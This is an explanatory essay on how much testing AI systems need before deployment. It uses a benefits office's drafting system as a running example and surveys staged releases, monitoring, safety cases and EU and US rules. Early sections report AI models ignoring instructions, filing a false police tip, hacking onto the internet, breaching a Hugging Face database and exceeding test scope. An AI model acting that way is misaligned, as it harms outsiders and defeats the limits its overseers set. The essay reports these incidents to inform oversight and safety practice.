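### When the test itself does harm

A silent trial is harmless only if the system has no way to act. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. One research model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page.

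In another test, Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. The tip arrived on 18 July, but Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, a delay the police called unacceptable.

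Anthropic judged that the reported cases had minimal real-world impact. It cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases when it tested them, but this is weaker evidence that they would stop cases nobody has found yet.

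Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), models including Claude Mythos 5 gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-deployment security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, also found that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 of its own test runs.

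If the benefits office's system can send email or change payments, it could email a real employer or stop someone's payments during a trial. During replay, the office should connect the system only to copies of its records and websites. During the silent trial, the system should have permission to read live records but not to change or send anything. The office should enforce these limits through the connection's permissions rather than through instructions to the system, because an instruction may fail to mention the action that does the harm. Someone should read the logs every day.

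### How OpenAI controls the move from research to release

Developers have begun to stage releases more formally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model can move to the next. In the first, the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in a closed environment without live internet access. Its employees then use the model for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring in the first stage, and more on the model's own behaviour and system-level controls as access widens.

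Limited use by a developer's own staff can reveal failures that earlier tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened with a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring that follows a whole task. The model's persistence, which helped it solve hard problems, also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

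This stage can still harm outsiders. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Separately, during a security test, OpenAI's models broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools. The risk grows as models get more access, and *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that models used by staff may reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

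OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face incident to test its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped their environment, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The engineers already knew about the incident when they built the monitoring, so passing the replay is a minimum requirement. A live incident in September was a better test. The system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

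Like OpenAI, the benefits office can hold a review between stages. Someone who isn't responsible for the project's deadline should check whether the pilot met its written conditions, and should have the power to send the system back a stage. OpenAI's reviews are internal, so outsiders have little way to judge how strict they are, though a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

### Monitoring and retesting

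Once the office starts widening use, it can't rely mainly on appeals to warn it of errors, because they arrive too slowly and come only from claimants who notice an error. The office should also regrade a random sample of letters every week. It can keep using the ratio *L*, but must reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Otherwise, after 1,000 correct letters in a row, it would take 22 wrong ones to set off the alarm.

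With this change and the same limit of 19, an error rate of 3 per cent sets off the alarm after about 180 graded letters on average. An error rate of 1 per cent causes a false alarm about once in 2,500. How many claimants receive wrong letters before the alarm depends on how far the office has widened use:

- If only 100 letters a week come from drafts and staff grade them all, the alarm comes in less than two weeks, after about five wrong letters.
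- If 2,000 letters a week come from drafts and staff grade 50, it takes nearly four weeks, and about 216 wrong letters go out.

The office should therefore grade more letters whenever it widens use, at least for the first few weeks. It should also track how often officers change a draft. If they make fewer changes, the drafts may have improved, or officers may have stopped reading carefully. The office can tell which by planting errors in some drafts and checking whether officers catch them.

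Changing the model, the prompt or the tools produces a different system. Penda designed AI Consult so that any model could replace GPT-4o, but Penda's staff had set the threshold for a red alert through the prompt and its examples. Another model might raise far more alerts with the same prompt, and clinicians would start to ignore them.

For a small change of prompt, the office could replay its stored claims along with a fresh sample. For a new model, it should add a silent trial in which the old and new systems read the same live claims. Only the claims that one system gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. Suppose 30 claims in 1,000 are like this, and the new model is right on 20 of them. If the two systems were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in ten, so the improvement is uncertain. The office should also examine the ten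 claims that only the old system got right, because they may share a feature, such as self-employment, that the new model handles badly. If the office adds a new tool that can change records, it should return to testing on copies.

If the office rents a model as an online service, the developer may update it without the office's involvement. The contract should keep the office on one version where possible, and the office should rerun a small stored set of claims every day to catch unannounced changes.

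### When an old result expires

Some test results go out of date even if the office changes nothing, because they concern what other people's models can do. AISI's tests of hacking ability show how quickly this can happen. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which it expected to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

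In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is still correct, but anyone who used it to judge what attackers could do with the best available model would have been badly wrong.

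The test doesn't show that these models can reliably break into well-defended organisations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Forecasts of this progress have gone out of date too. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded both trends. Over a year, the tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the earlier rate and 5.9 times as long at the later one.

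Engadget reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The office should put an expiry date on its own security assessment and move that date forward when a much stronger model appears. Its measurements of wrong awards can stay valid for longer if the system, the rules and the mix of claims stay the same.

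## How much evidence should come before deployment

Trials take time, and while they run, the benefits office keeps deciding claims the old way. At some point the office has to judge that it has tested enough. It can start by working out how many errors the system could make before doing more harm than good.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose each correct case brings a gain *b*, each error that nobody catches costs *h*, and the system gets a share *p* of cases wrong. The average gain per case is

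(1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*,

which is zero when

*p* = *b*/(*b* + *h*).

Suppose a correct award is worth £10, counting the officer's time and the value to the claimant of an earlier payment, and a wrong one costs £500 in missed rent, borrowing and appeals. The break-even error rate is then 10/510, or about 2 per cent. By the rule of three, about 150 claims without a failure would suggest that the error rate is below that.

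The answer depends heavily on *h*, which is much harder to estimate than officers' time. If the average error costs £5,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.2 per cent and the office needs about 1,500 claims without an error. The office should do the calculation with the lowest and highest costs it finds plausible, and spend time refining the estimate only if the two lead to different decisions.

The 150 claims also include an allowance for caution. If the office initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, its average estimate after *n* clean claims is 1/(*n* + 2), which drops below the break-even rate after 50 claims. An office that only wanted to come out ahead on average could stop there. The other 100 claims are needed to be 95 per cent confident, and whether to require them depends partly on who should suffer if the office is wrong.

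### Comparing the system with the officers

The break-even rule compares the system with nothing at all, but the office already has officers, and they make mistakes too. Let *q* be their error rate and *s* the saving on each claim, whether or not the award is right. Switching to the system is worthwhile if

*p* < *q* + *s*/*h*.

If officers get 5 per cent of letters wrong and *s* is £10, the limit rises from 2 to 7 per cent, so the system could make 40 per cent more errors than the officers and still pass.

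The savings and the errors fall on different people. Suppose £7 of the £10 is officers' time and £3 is the value of earlier payment, while the claimant bears the whole £500. Claimants as a group then gain only if the error rate is below 5.6 per cent. At 6.5 per cent, on 100,000 claims a year, the office saves £700,000. Claimants gain £300,000 from earlier payment but lose £750,000 through 1,500 extra wrong awards. The total is still positive, so an office that looked only at the total would deploy the model.

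The office can prevent this by requiring the system to make no more errors than the officers do, both overall and for each main kind of claim. Without the second condition, fewer errors on employees' claims could hide more errors on self-employed people's claims. The same graders should measure the system's and the officers' error rates, because officers' mistakes often go unnoticed until somebody looks for them.

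### What another test is worth

A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the office thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the system gets 3 per cent of letters wrong and a 30 per cent chance that it gets 10 per cent wrong. Compared with the officers, the better version gains £20 a claim, with £10 from the saving and £10 from fewer errors. The worse version loses £15 a claim. The office expects to use the system for two years, or 200,000 claims. If it deployed the system immediately and never checked it, the average gain would be £9.50 a claim, or £1.9 million in all.

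The office could instead spend a month testing the system on 200 claims and reject it if it gets more than 11 wrong. This test gives the right answer about 98 per cent of the time, whichever version the office has. The expected total rises to about £2.6 million, even though the office loses a month of possible gains.

Repeating the test would not be worth the cost. Once the system has passed, the office can be more than 99 per cent sure that it has the better version. Even perfect knowledge would save it only about £21,000 on average, while another month's delay would cost about £165,000.

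That reasoning applies only to more tests of the same kind. If the first 200 claims were closed files, the office still doesn't know what happens when tired officers review live drafts, and a test of that could be worth much more than its cost. The calculation also includes only two possible error rates. If the true rate is close to 7 per cent, the office can't tell from 200 claims which side of the limit it falls on, but then the decision makes little difference to the total.

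The office can also learn by using the system, as long as it grades the letters and can go back to the old process. The last column of the table shows how many more wrong letters go out in the first month than the officers would have sent.

| Plan | Expected gain over two years | Extra wrong letters in the first month, if the system is the worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Use it for every claim and never check | £1.9 million | 417 |
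| Test 200 claims for a month, then decide | £2.62 million | 0 |
| Use it for 5 per cent of claims for a month, grade them all, then decide | £2.69 million | 21 |
| Use it for every claim for a month, grade a large sample, then decide | £2.76 million | 417 |

Starting at full scale and withdrawing if the results are bad has the highest expected gain, but it beats the small release by only about £75,000. In the bad case, nearly 400 more people would get a wrong letter than with the small release. Most offices would presumably give up £75,000 to avoid that, and they could also run the 200-claim test before the small release.

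### Errors that last, and errors that repeat

These sums assume that the office can undo its decision. It can withdraw the system, but a claimant who lost a home over a wrong refusal doesn't get it back when the corrected payment arrives. The office should therefore set a much stricter limit on errors that money can't put right than on those it can. It also has to keep enough officers to return to the old process, which it may not be able to do if half of them have left by the time the errors appear.

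A system's errors can also occur together. Officers who get 5 per cent of 100,000 claims wrong make about 5,000 errors a year, and if their mistakes are independent, the number will rarely differ from that by more than about 140. A system might instead have 19 chances in 20 of a 3 per cent error rate, and one chance in 20 of misreading a common rule and getting 43 per cent wrong. Its average error rate is also 5 per cent, but in the bad case 43,000 people receive a wrong award within a year if nobody notices. An appeals team that can handle 10,000 cases a year would need more than four years to clear them, so each error does more harm than it would alone. If every office in the country rents the same model, they may all make these errors in the same year.

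A repeated error is at least easier to correct than scattered ones. Once the office finds the misread rule, a program can identify every affected claim and recalculate the award, which is impossible for 5,000 unrelated errors. Early detection matters most, which is one more reason to expand use slowly.

### Testing with users or learning from release

People who agree with this arithmetic can still disagree about how much evidence should come before deployment. One position is that a developer or deployer should show that a system works with real users before the public depends on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues recommended this for health care after their experiment with medical scenarios. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give a more general reason in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argue that debates about AI ethics usually assume that systems do what their makers promise, and that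 many systems in use do not. In terms of the break-even rule, they question *b*, because an office can't weigh a system's benefits against its harms until somebody has shown that the benefits exist.

The benefits office could run such a test in weeks, because it needs to know only whether its own officers make fewer errors with its own system. The usual objection is that these tests take too long, and newer models had replaced the ones in the medical experiment by the time it was published. But most of that delay came from research and publication.

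OpenAI has long argued for what it calls iterative deployment, in which a developer releases models gradually and learns from their use. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and because gradual release gives society time to adapt.

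OpenAI's staff tried out a model built for long tasks and found failures that support part of the argument. In some, each action looked acceptable but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Checking actions one at a time can't catch this problem of composition. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained them to do better. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This evidence comes from the company whose policy it supports, but a fixed set of tests seems unlikely to have found failures that nobody had thought of.

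Critics object that gradual release tests models on people who never agreed to take part. One reply is that the first users in this case were OpenAI's own employees. That reply is weaker for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and weaker still when a benefits office uses the model, because claimants can't choose another office.

Another objection is that lessons from one model help only if the next is not very different. OpenAI largely concedes this, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive and accepting that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might limit the model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself.

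Both positions assume that tests without real users miss important failures, but they differ on who those users should be. The participants in the medical experiment knew they were in a study and were acting out an illness, so a bad answer hurt nobody. Once a gradual release reaches the public, it relies on people with real problems, whom a bad answer could hurt.

### Making errors less costly

Another approach puts less weight on the decision to deploy and more on what happens after an error. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad range of defences against AI's risks, of which making models behave well is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast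 models improve, and they want institutions to reform as well as provide stability.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They observed that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical, because testers can't anticipate every condition a complex model will meet. Their example was the Epic sepsis model. Many hospitals used it before testing it locally, however, which suggests that such caution is common but not automatic.

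Resilience raises the break-even rate by lowering *h*. If the office introduced emergency payments and a two-day correction service, and the average cost of an error fell from £500 to £100, the break-even rate would rise from 2 to 9 per cent, and about 32 claims without an error would support it. The service would also help people affected by errors that no test could have predicted, including errors by officers.

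Like appeals, a correction service misses claimants who don't notice an error. The office might also treat a good appeals process as permission to send out worse letters. It can deal with both problems by checking how many of the errors it finds when regrading its weekly sample of letters had gone unreported by claimants. If most errors go unreported, *h* has not fallen to £100.

### Waiting periods for the most powerful models

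This reasoning does not work well if a single failure could be catastrophic. If the possible harm is 100 million times the gain from a successful use, the break-even rule requires about 300 million clean tests, and a trial like the office's is useless. A developer also cannot safely release such a model to 5 per cent of users and withdraw it if things go badly.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers of the strongest models should meet requirements in advance. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* described a system of checkpoints as one possible mechanism. A model that reached a set level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before its developer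 could develop it further or deploy it. Amodei also thought a slower pace was worthwhile only if companies used the time to improve safeguards, and the same condition applies to waiting for any test.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
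- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a training run, internal use or a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
- A much more capable model could not help to build the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Regulators could stop a model that passed a threshold of capability without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei proposed no figures for these thresholds.

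The waiting period therefore restricts what a developer does with a new model inside the company. The benefits office would not have to wait 90 days for its drafting system.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he argued big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's outline partly answers this objection because it would bind only frontier companies. But a smaller company trying to catch up would have to take on the costs as it reached the threshold, which could protect the leaders. The exemption also has a drawback, since safety advocates worry about small models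 that anyone can download and alter (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

Sacks had taken a different position in September. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it necessary. He said they needed no new law because they already faced heavy liability for a damaging cyberattack and customers already punished companies for unpredictable models. Amodei replies that one company that ignored voluntary limits could endanger everyone, and he wants regulation in addition to liability. He has the better argument for the worst harms, because a court can't make a company pay more than it owns. Governments can rely more on liability for ordinary harms, such as wrong benefit awards.

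In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports the plan's main elements but doubts they would constrain companies, because a company that wanted to could game its risk reports. He thinks evaluators inside the company would partly address this, but says the laboratories have not so far given them the full access they promised.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build such systems first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei doesn't explain this last belief, which is important to his argument against a pause.

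OpenAI's leaders have also moved towards requiring proof in advance. VandeHei and Allen describe a memo in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that laboratories should prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. This can be compatible with iterative deployment, since a developer can learn from use when mistakes are small and reversible, and require proof first when they are large or irreversible.

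### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. The safety of gradual release depends on how soon failures appear and whether anyone can reverse them. OpenAI's view depends on progress being fairly continuous. Sacks and Amodei disagree partly about how much compliance would cost a small firm, and somebody could estimate that from a draft law. In the office, a trial would show how many errors claimants report without prompting.

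Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. For example, the office is choosing between deploying the system for every claim immediately and testing it for a month. If the system is the worse version, deploying it produces 417 extra wrong letters that month. If it is the better version, waiting means that officers send 167 wrong letters that the system would have got right. The chances of these are 30 and 70 per cent, so on average deploying immediately adds 125 wrong letters and waiting adds 117. The choice therefore makes almost no difference to claimants as a group, and someone who counts only totals would choose on the basis of the £10 saving.

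Many people would still want the test first. They might say that the office is more responsible for harm it causes with a new system than for harm it fails to prevent, or that it shouldn't take chances with people who can't refuse. A defender of early deployment can reply that the 167 people are just as poor and wronged, and that nobody hears about them because their letters look routine. More data on the system would not resolve this argument.

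The office can make the choice easier by taking on some of the risk. If it compensates every affected claimant for the full cost of an error, the people who gain from early deployment also pay for its mistakes, and the office has a reason to test properly. However, it can compensate claimants only for errors that someone finds, and compensation can't cover every loss.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Engineers write them in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It treats full safety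 cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the rigour of aviation hard to match.

The benefits office has an easier task, since it knows the job and can limit what the system does. Its main claim might be that for the next six months, with an officer reviewing every draft, no more than 5 per cent of letters will be wrong, the officers' present error rate. Suppose that 96 per cent of claims involve familiar combinations of circumstances, well represented in the tests, and 4 per cent do not. A sketch of the case could look like this.

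| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 2 per cent of letters on familiar claims will be wrong | 150 random familiar claims, sent through the whole system without an error | The graders missed nothing, and future claims will resemble these |
| An officer will decide every claim with an unfamiliar combination | A program compares each claim's circumstances with a list of tested combinations | The system has read the circumstances correctly |
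| No error will leave a claimant without money for long | Records of how quickly staff correct errors and make emergency payments | A claimant or a grader will notice the error |
| The office can stop using the system within a day | A rehearsal | Enough officers remain to decide claims by hand |

The second row is there because the office doesn't know how well the system combines skills on unfamiliar claims. Without it, the system would handle those claims too, and the argument would have to assume that skills which work together on familiar claims also work together on the rest. There is plenty of evidence against relying on that assumption. Writing it down lets the office calculate how much depends on it. If 2 per cent of the familiar claims go wrong, the argument's main claim still holds even if the system fails on 77 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The average would then look acceptable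 while about 3,000 people a year, nearly all with unusual lives, received the wrong award. The office should send the unfamiliar claims to officers to protect that group, even though the overall target doesn't require it.

This replaces a large assumption with a smaller one, that the system can recognise an unfamiliar claim. If the model overlooks a new partner in a handwritten note, the claim will look familiar and go through. Officers can test the system by sorting a random sample of claims themselves before they see how it sorted them. If the system misses one unfamiliar claim in ten, about 400 people a year are still exposed, and the office can decide whether to accept that or have a person read every handwritten note.

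A safety case can mislead when its writers want the system approved, because they tend to look for supporting evidence. Mowshowitz's worry about risk reports applies here too. The office should ask the person who reviews each stage of the release to also attack the argument, starting with the assumptions column. It should reopen the case whenever an assumption stops being true. If a change in the law doubled the share of unfamiliar claims to 8 per cent, the tests would be as good as before, but officers would have twice as many claims to decide by hand.

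## What law and official guidance require of developers and deployers

Governments are beginning to require some of the evidence that would go into a safety case, though nobody requires the benefits office to write one. These rules vary greatly in how binding they are.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Law, but the duties for benefits systems apply only from 2 December 2027 |
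| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Law, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | In force, as an instruction within government |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Voluntary |
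| Change-control plans for medical software | US device makers that choose to have one | A statute allows the plans, and a maker must keep to the plan it agreed |
| Guidance on banks' models | US banks | Supervisors' expectations, not law |

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

Suppose the office is in an EU country. The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes a public authority's use of AI to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

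These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them for the listed uses until 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed whether or not the standards are finished by then, so nobody should plan on a further extension.

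The European Commission's *Article 9* contains the main testing rule. Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Setting the metric beforehand stops a provider from testing first and then reporting whichever figure looks best, such as that the system reads 99 per cent of dates correctly, when it gets only 90 per cent of awards right.

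The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. The office's system is meant to prepare correct awards, so on a natural reading the provider must test it on whole claims, not just on each of the five steps separately.

Article 9 also requires the provider to analyse known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Given how much research on composition has been published, a provider would have trouble arguing that nobody could foresee failures on new combinations. This is so even though it might not have foreseen a particular failure, such as its system confusing two dates when a claimant has just moved in with a partner.

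Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate." Providers of benefits systems assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to check their work before release.

EU data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. An office whose officers approve almost every draft a language model writes might therefore be making automated decisions, even though a person signs each letter.

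### When the office itself is the provider

The Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of a system that uses the model. The duties for high-risk systems fall on the system's provider, which may be neither the model's developer nor a software supplier.

If the office builds its own harness around a rented model and puts the result into service under its own name, the office is the provider. According to the summary of Article 25 in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on someone else's system, modifies it substantially, or uses it for a high-risk purpose. An office can take on these duties unintentionally, for example by buying a general writing assistant and then using it to decide claims, which is a high-risk purpose.

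If the office buys a finished claims system and does not change it, it is only a deployer. Article 26 requires it to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. The office must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell claimants that AI helps decide their claims. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using the system and report the problem.

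Article 26 imposes no general duty to test a system before use. The supplier must test the system but may never have seen the office's claims, and the office has no explicit duty to try the system on them. An office that relied on the supplier's declared accuracy could comply with Article 26 and still not learn how the system handles unusual claims until the letters to those claimants had gone out.

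According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, which reproduces the Act's text, a listed system can also be exempt from the high-risk category if it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. In data protection law, profiling means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's economic situation. A system that reads a claimant's income and calculates an award probably profiles people in this sense.

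However, an office could buy one tool that extracts dates, another that suggests rules and a third that drafts letters. Each might look preparatory on its own, but together they would determine most awards. An authority could well treat the three as one system, and the office should too, because the errors the office is concerned about arise when the tools are used together.

### Dates, trials and who sees the results

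The duties apply immediately if the office first uses the system after 2 December 2027. If it starts earlier, the amended Act gives providers and deployers of systems for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly after December 2027.

At 100,000 claims a year, an office that went live just before the deadline could therefore decide about 267,000 claims before the high-risk duties applied to it, but one still testing that month would have to comply from its first letter.

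Before first use, a public body must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how claimants can complain. The office can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating what that covers. It can hardly describe the risk of harm properly without an error rate, although Article 27 doesn't require one.

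Article 60 allows a provider to test a high-risk system in real conditions before release. The provider must submit a plan to the national authority, and the test can normally last up to six months, with one extension of the same length. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw, and staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These rules would probably cover a supervised pilot, and they might also cover a silent trial on live claims. The office has little need for this route before December 2027, because until then it can put the system into service without meeting the high-risk duties.

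Consent protects claimants but can distort the trial's results. Suppose 4 per cent of claims involve unfamiliar combinations of circumstances. If 60 per cent of ordinary claimants agree to take part but only 30 per cent of those with unfamiliar claims do, unfamiliar claims will make up about 2 per cent of the trial. The office would have to count refusals by type of claim and reweight its results.

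The people affected by the system see little of this evidence.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Test logs and reports | The provider | The authorities, on request |
| Declared accuracy | The provider | The deployer, and the public through an EU database |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The office | The authority, with a summary for the public |
| Notice of AI use, and an explanation on request | The office | The claimant |

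A claimant could look up the system's accuracy figure of 97 per cent. The test reports might show how it did on people who changed jobs and moved in the same month, but normally only the provider and the authorities would have them. The office has no general right to see these reports either, so it should ask for results by type of claim before it signs a contract.

### Who pays for a wrong award

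The AI Act lets authorities impose fines but doesn't compensate claimants. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for some harms that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the person has shown to be likely. That would help in a case where a model failed to combine two skills, because an outsider can rarely show why it failed at them together after passing a test of each.

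A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. A developer that had chosen not to test a combination of skills could not rely on the defence.

The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, which is the usual result of a wrong award, so a claimant who lost a month's rent could not use it. Because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, that claimant depends on national law, which usually means an appeal or a claim against the public body. That body will bear most of the cost unless its contract passes some of it to the supplier.

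Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how large such a cost can be. From 2016, a conventional computer program averaged people's annual income over the year and demanded repayments from those whose past benefits then looked too high. The annual figures were often correct, but benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight. The government later conceded that the method was unlawful and repaid more than A$700 million.

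### Federal agencies, Colorado and the White House accord

US federal agencies have the duty that EU deployers lack. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets out how agencies may use AI. The memorandum requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that decisions on critical federal benefits are high-impact.

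For those uses an agency must do the following:

- It must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes.
- It must assess the system's impact, including its benefits compared with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
- After deployment it must monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, and give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal.

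An agency that doesn't comply has to stop using the system. Agencies must test the model even if they cannot see its code or data. They can send queries and examine the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back. A vendor that receives the test data could train the model on it, and OMB wants agencies to make sure this doesn't happen. The simplest way is for the agency to run the queries itself and keep the answers private.

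Pilots of limited size and length are exempt from these requirements if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though people should be able to opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work, but the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The pilot exemption could matter a good deal. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 reported uses, most of them still in pilots or earlier stages. It also found that agencies differed substantially in how many of their uses they called high-impact.

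One reason may be the phrase "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets policy on federal hiring, told agencies that AI tools for evaluating job applicants are usually not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the agency's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being subject to the safeguards.

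The memo concerns hiring, but a benefits agency could use the same reasoning for drafts that officers approve. That would be reasonable if the officers reviewed each claim independently. The agency can find out whether they do only by testing them, and the exemption removes its duty to test. An officer who misses eight in ten of the errors caused by misleading letters has not independently justified those awards.

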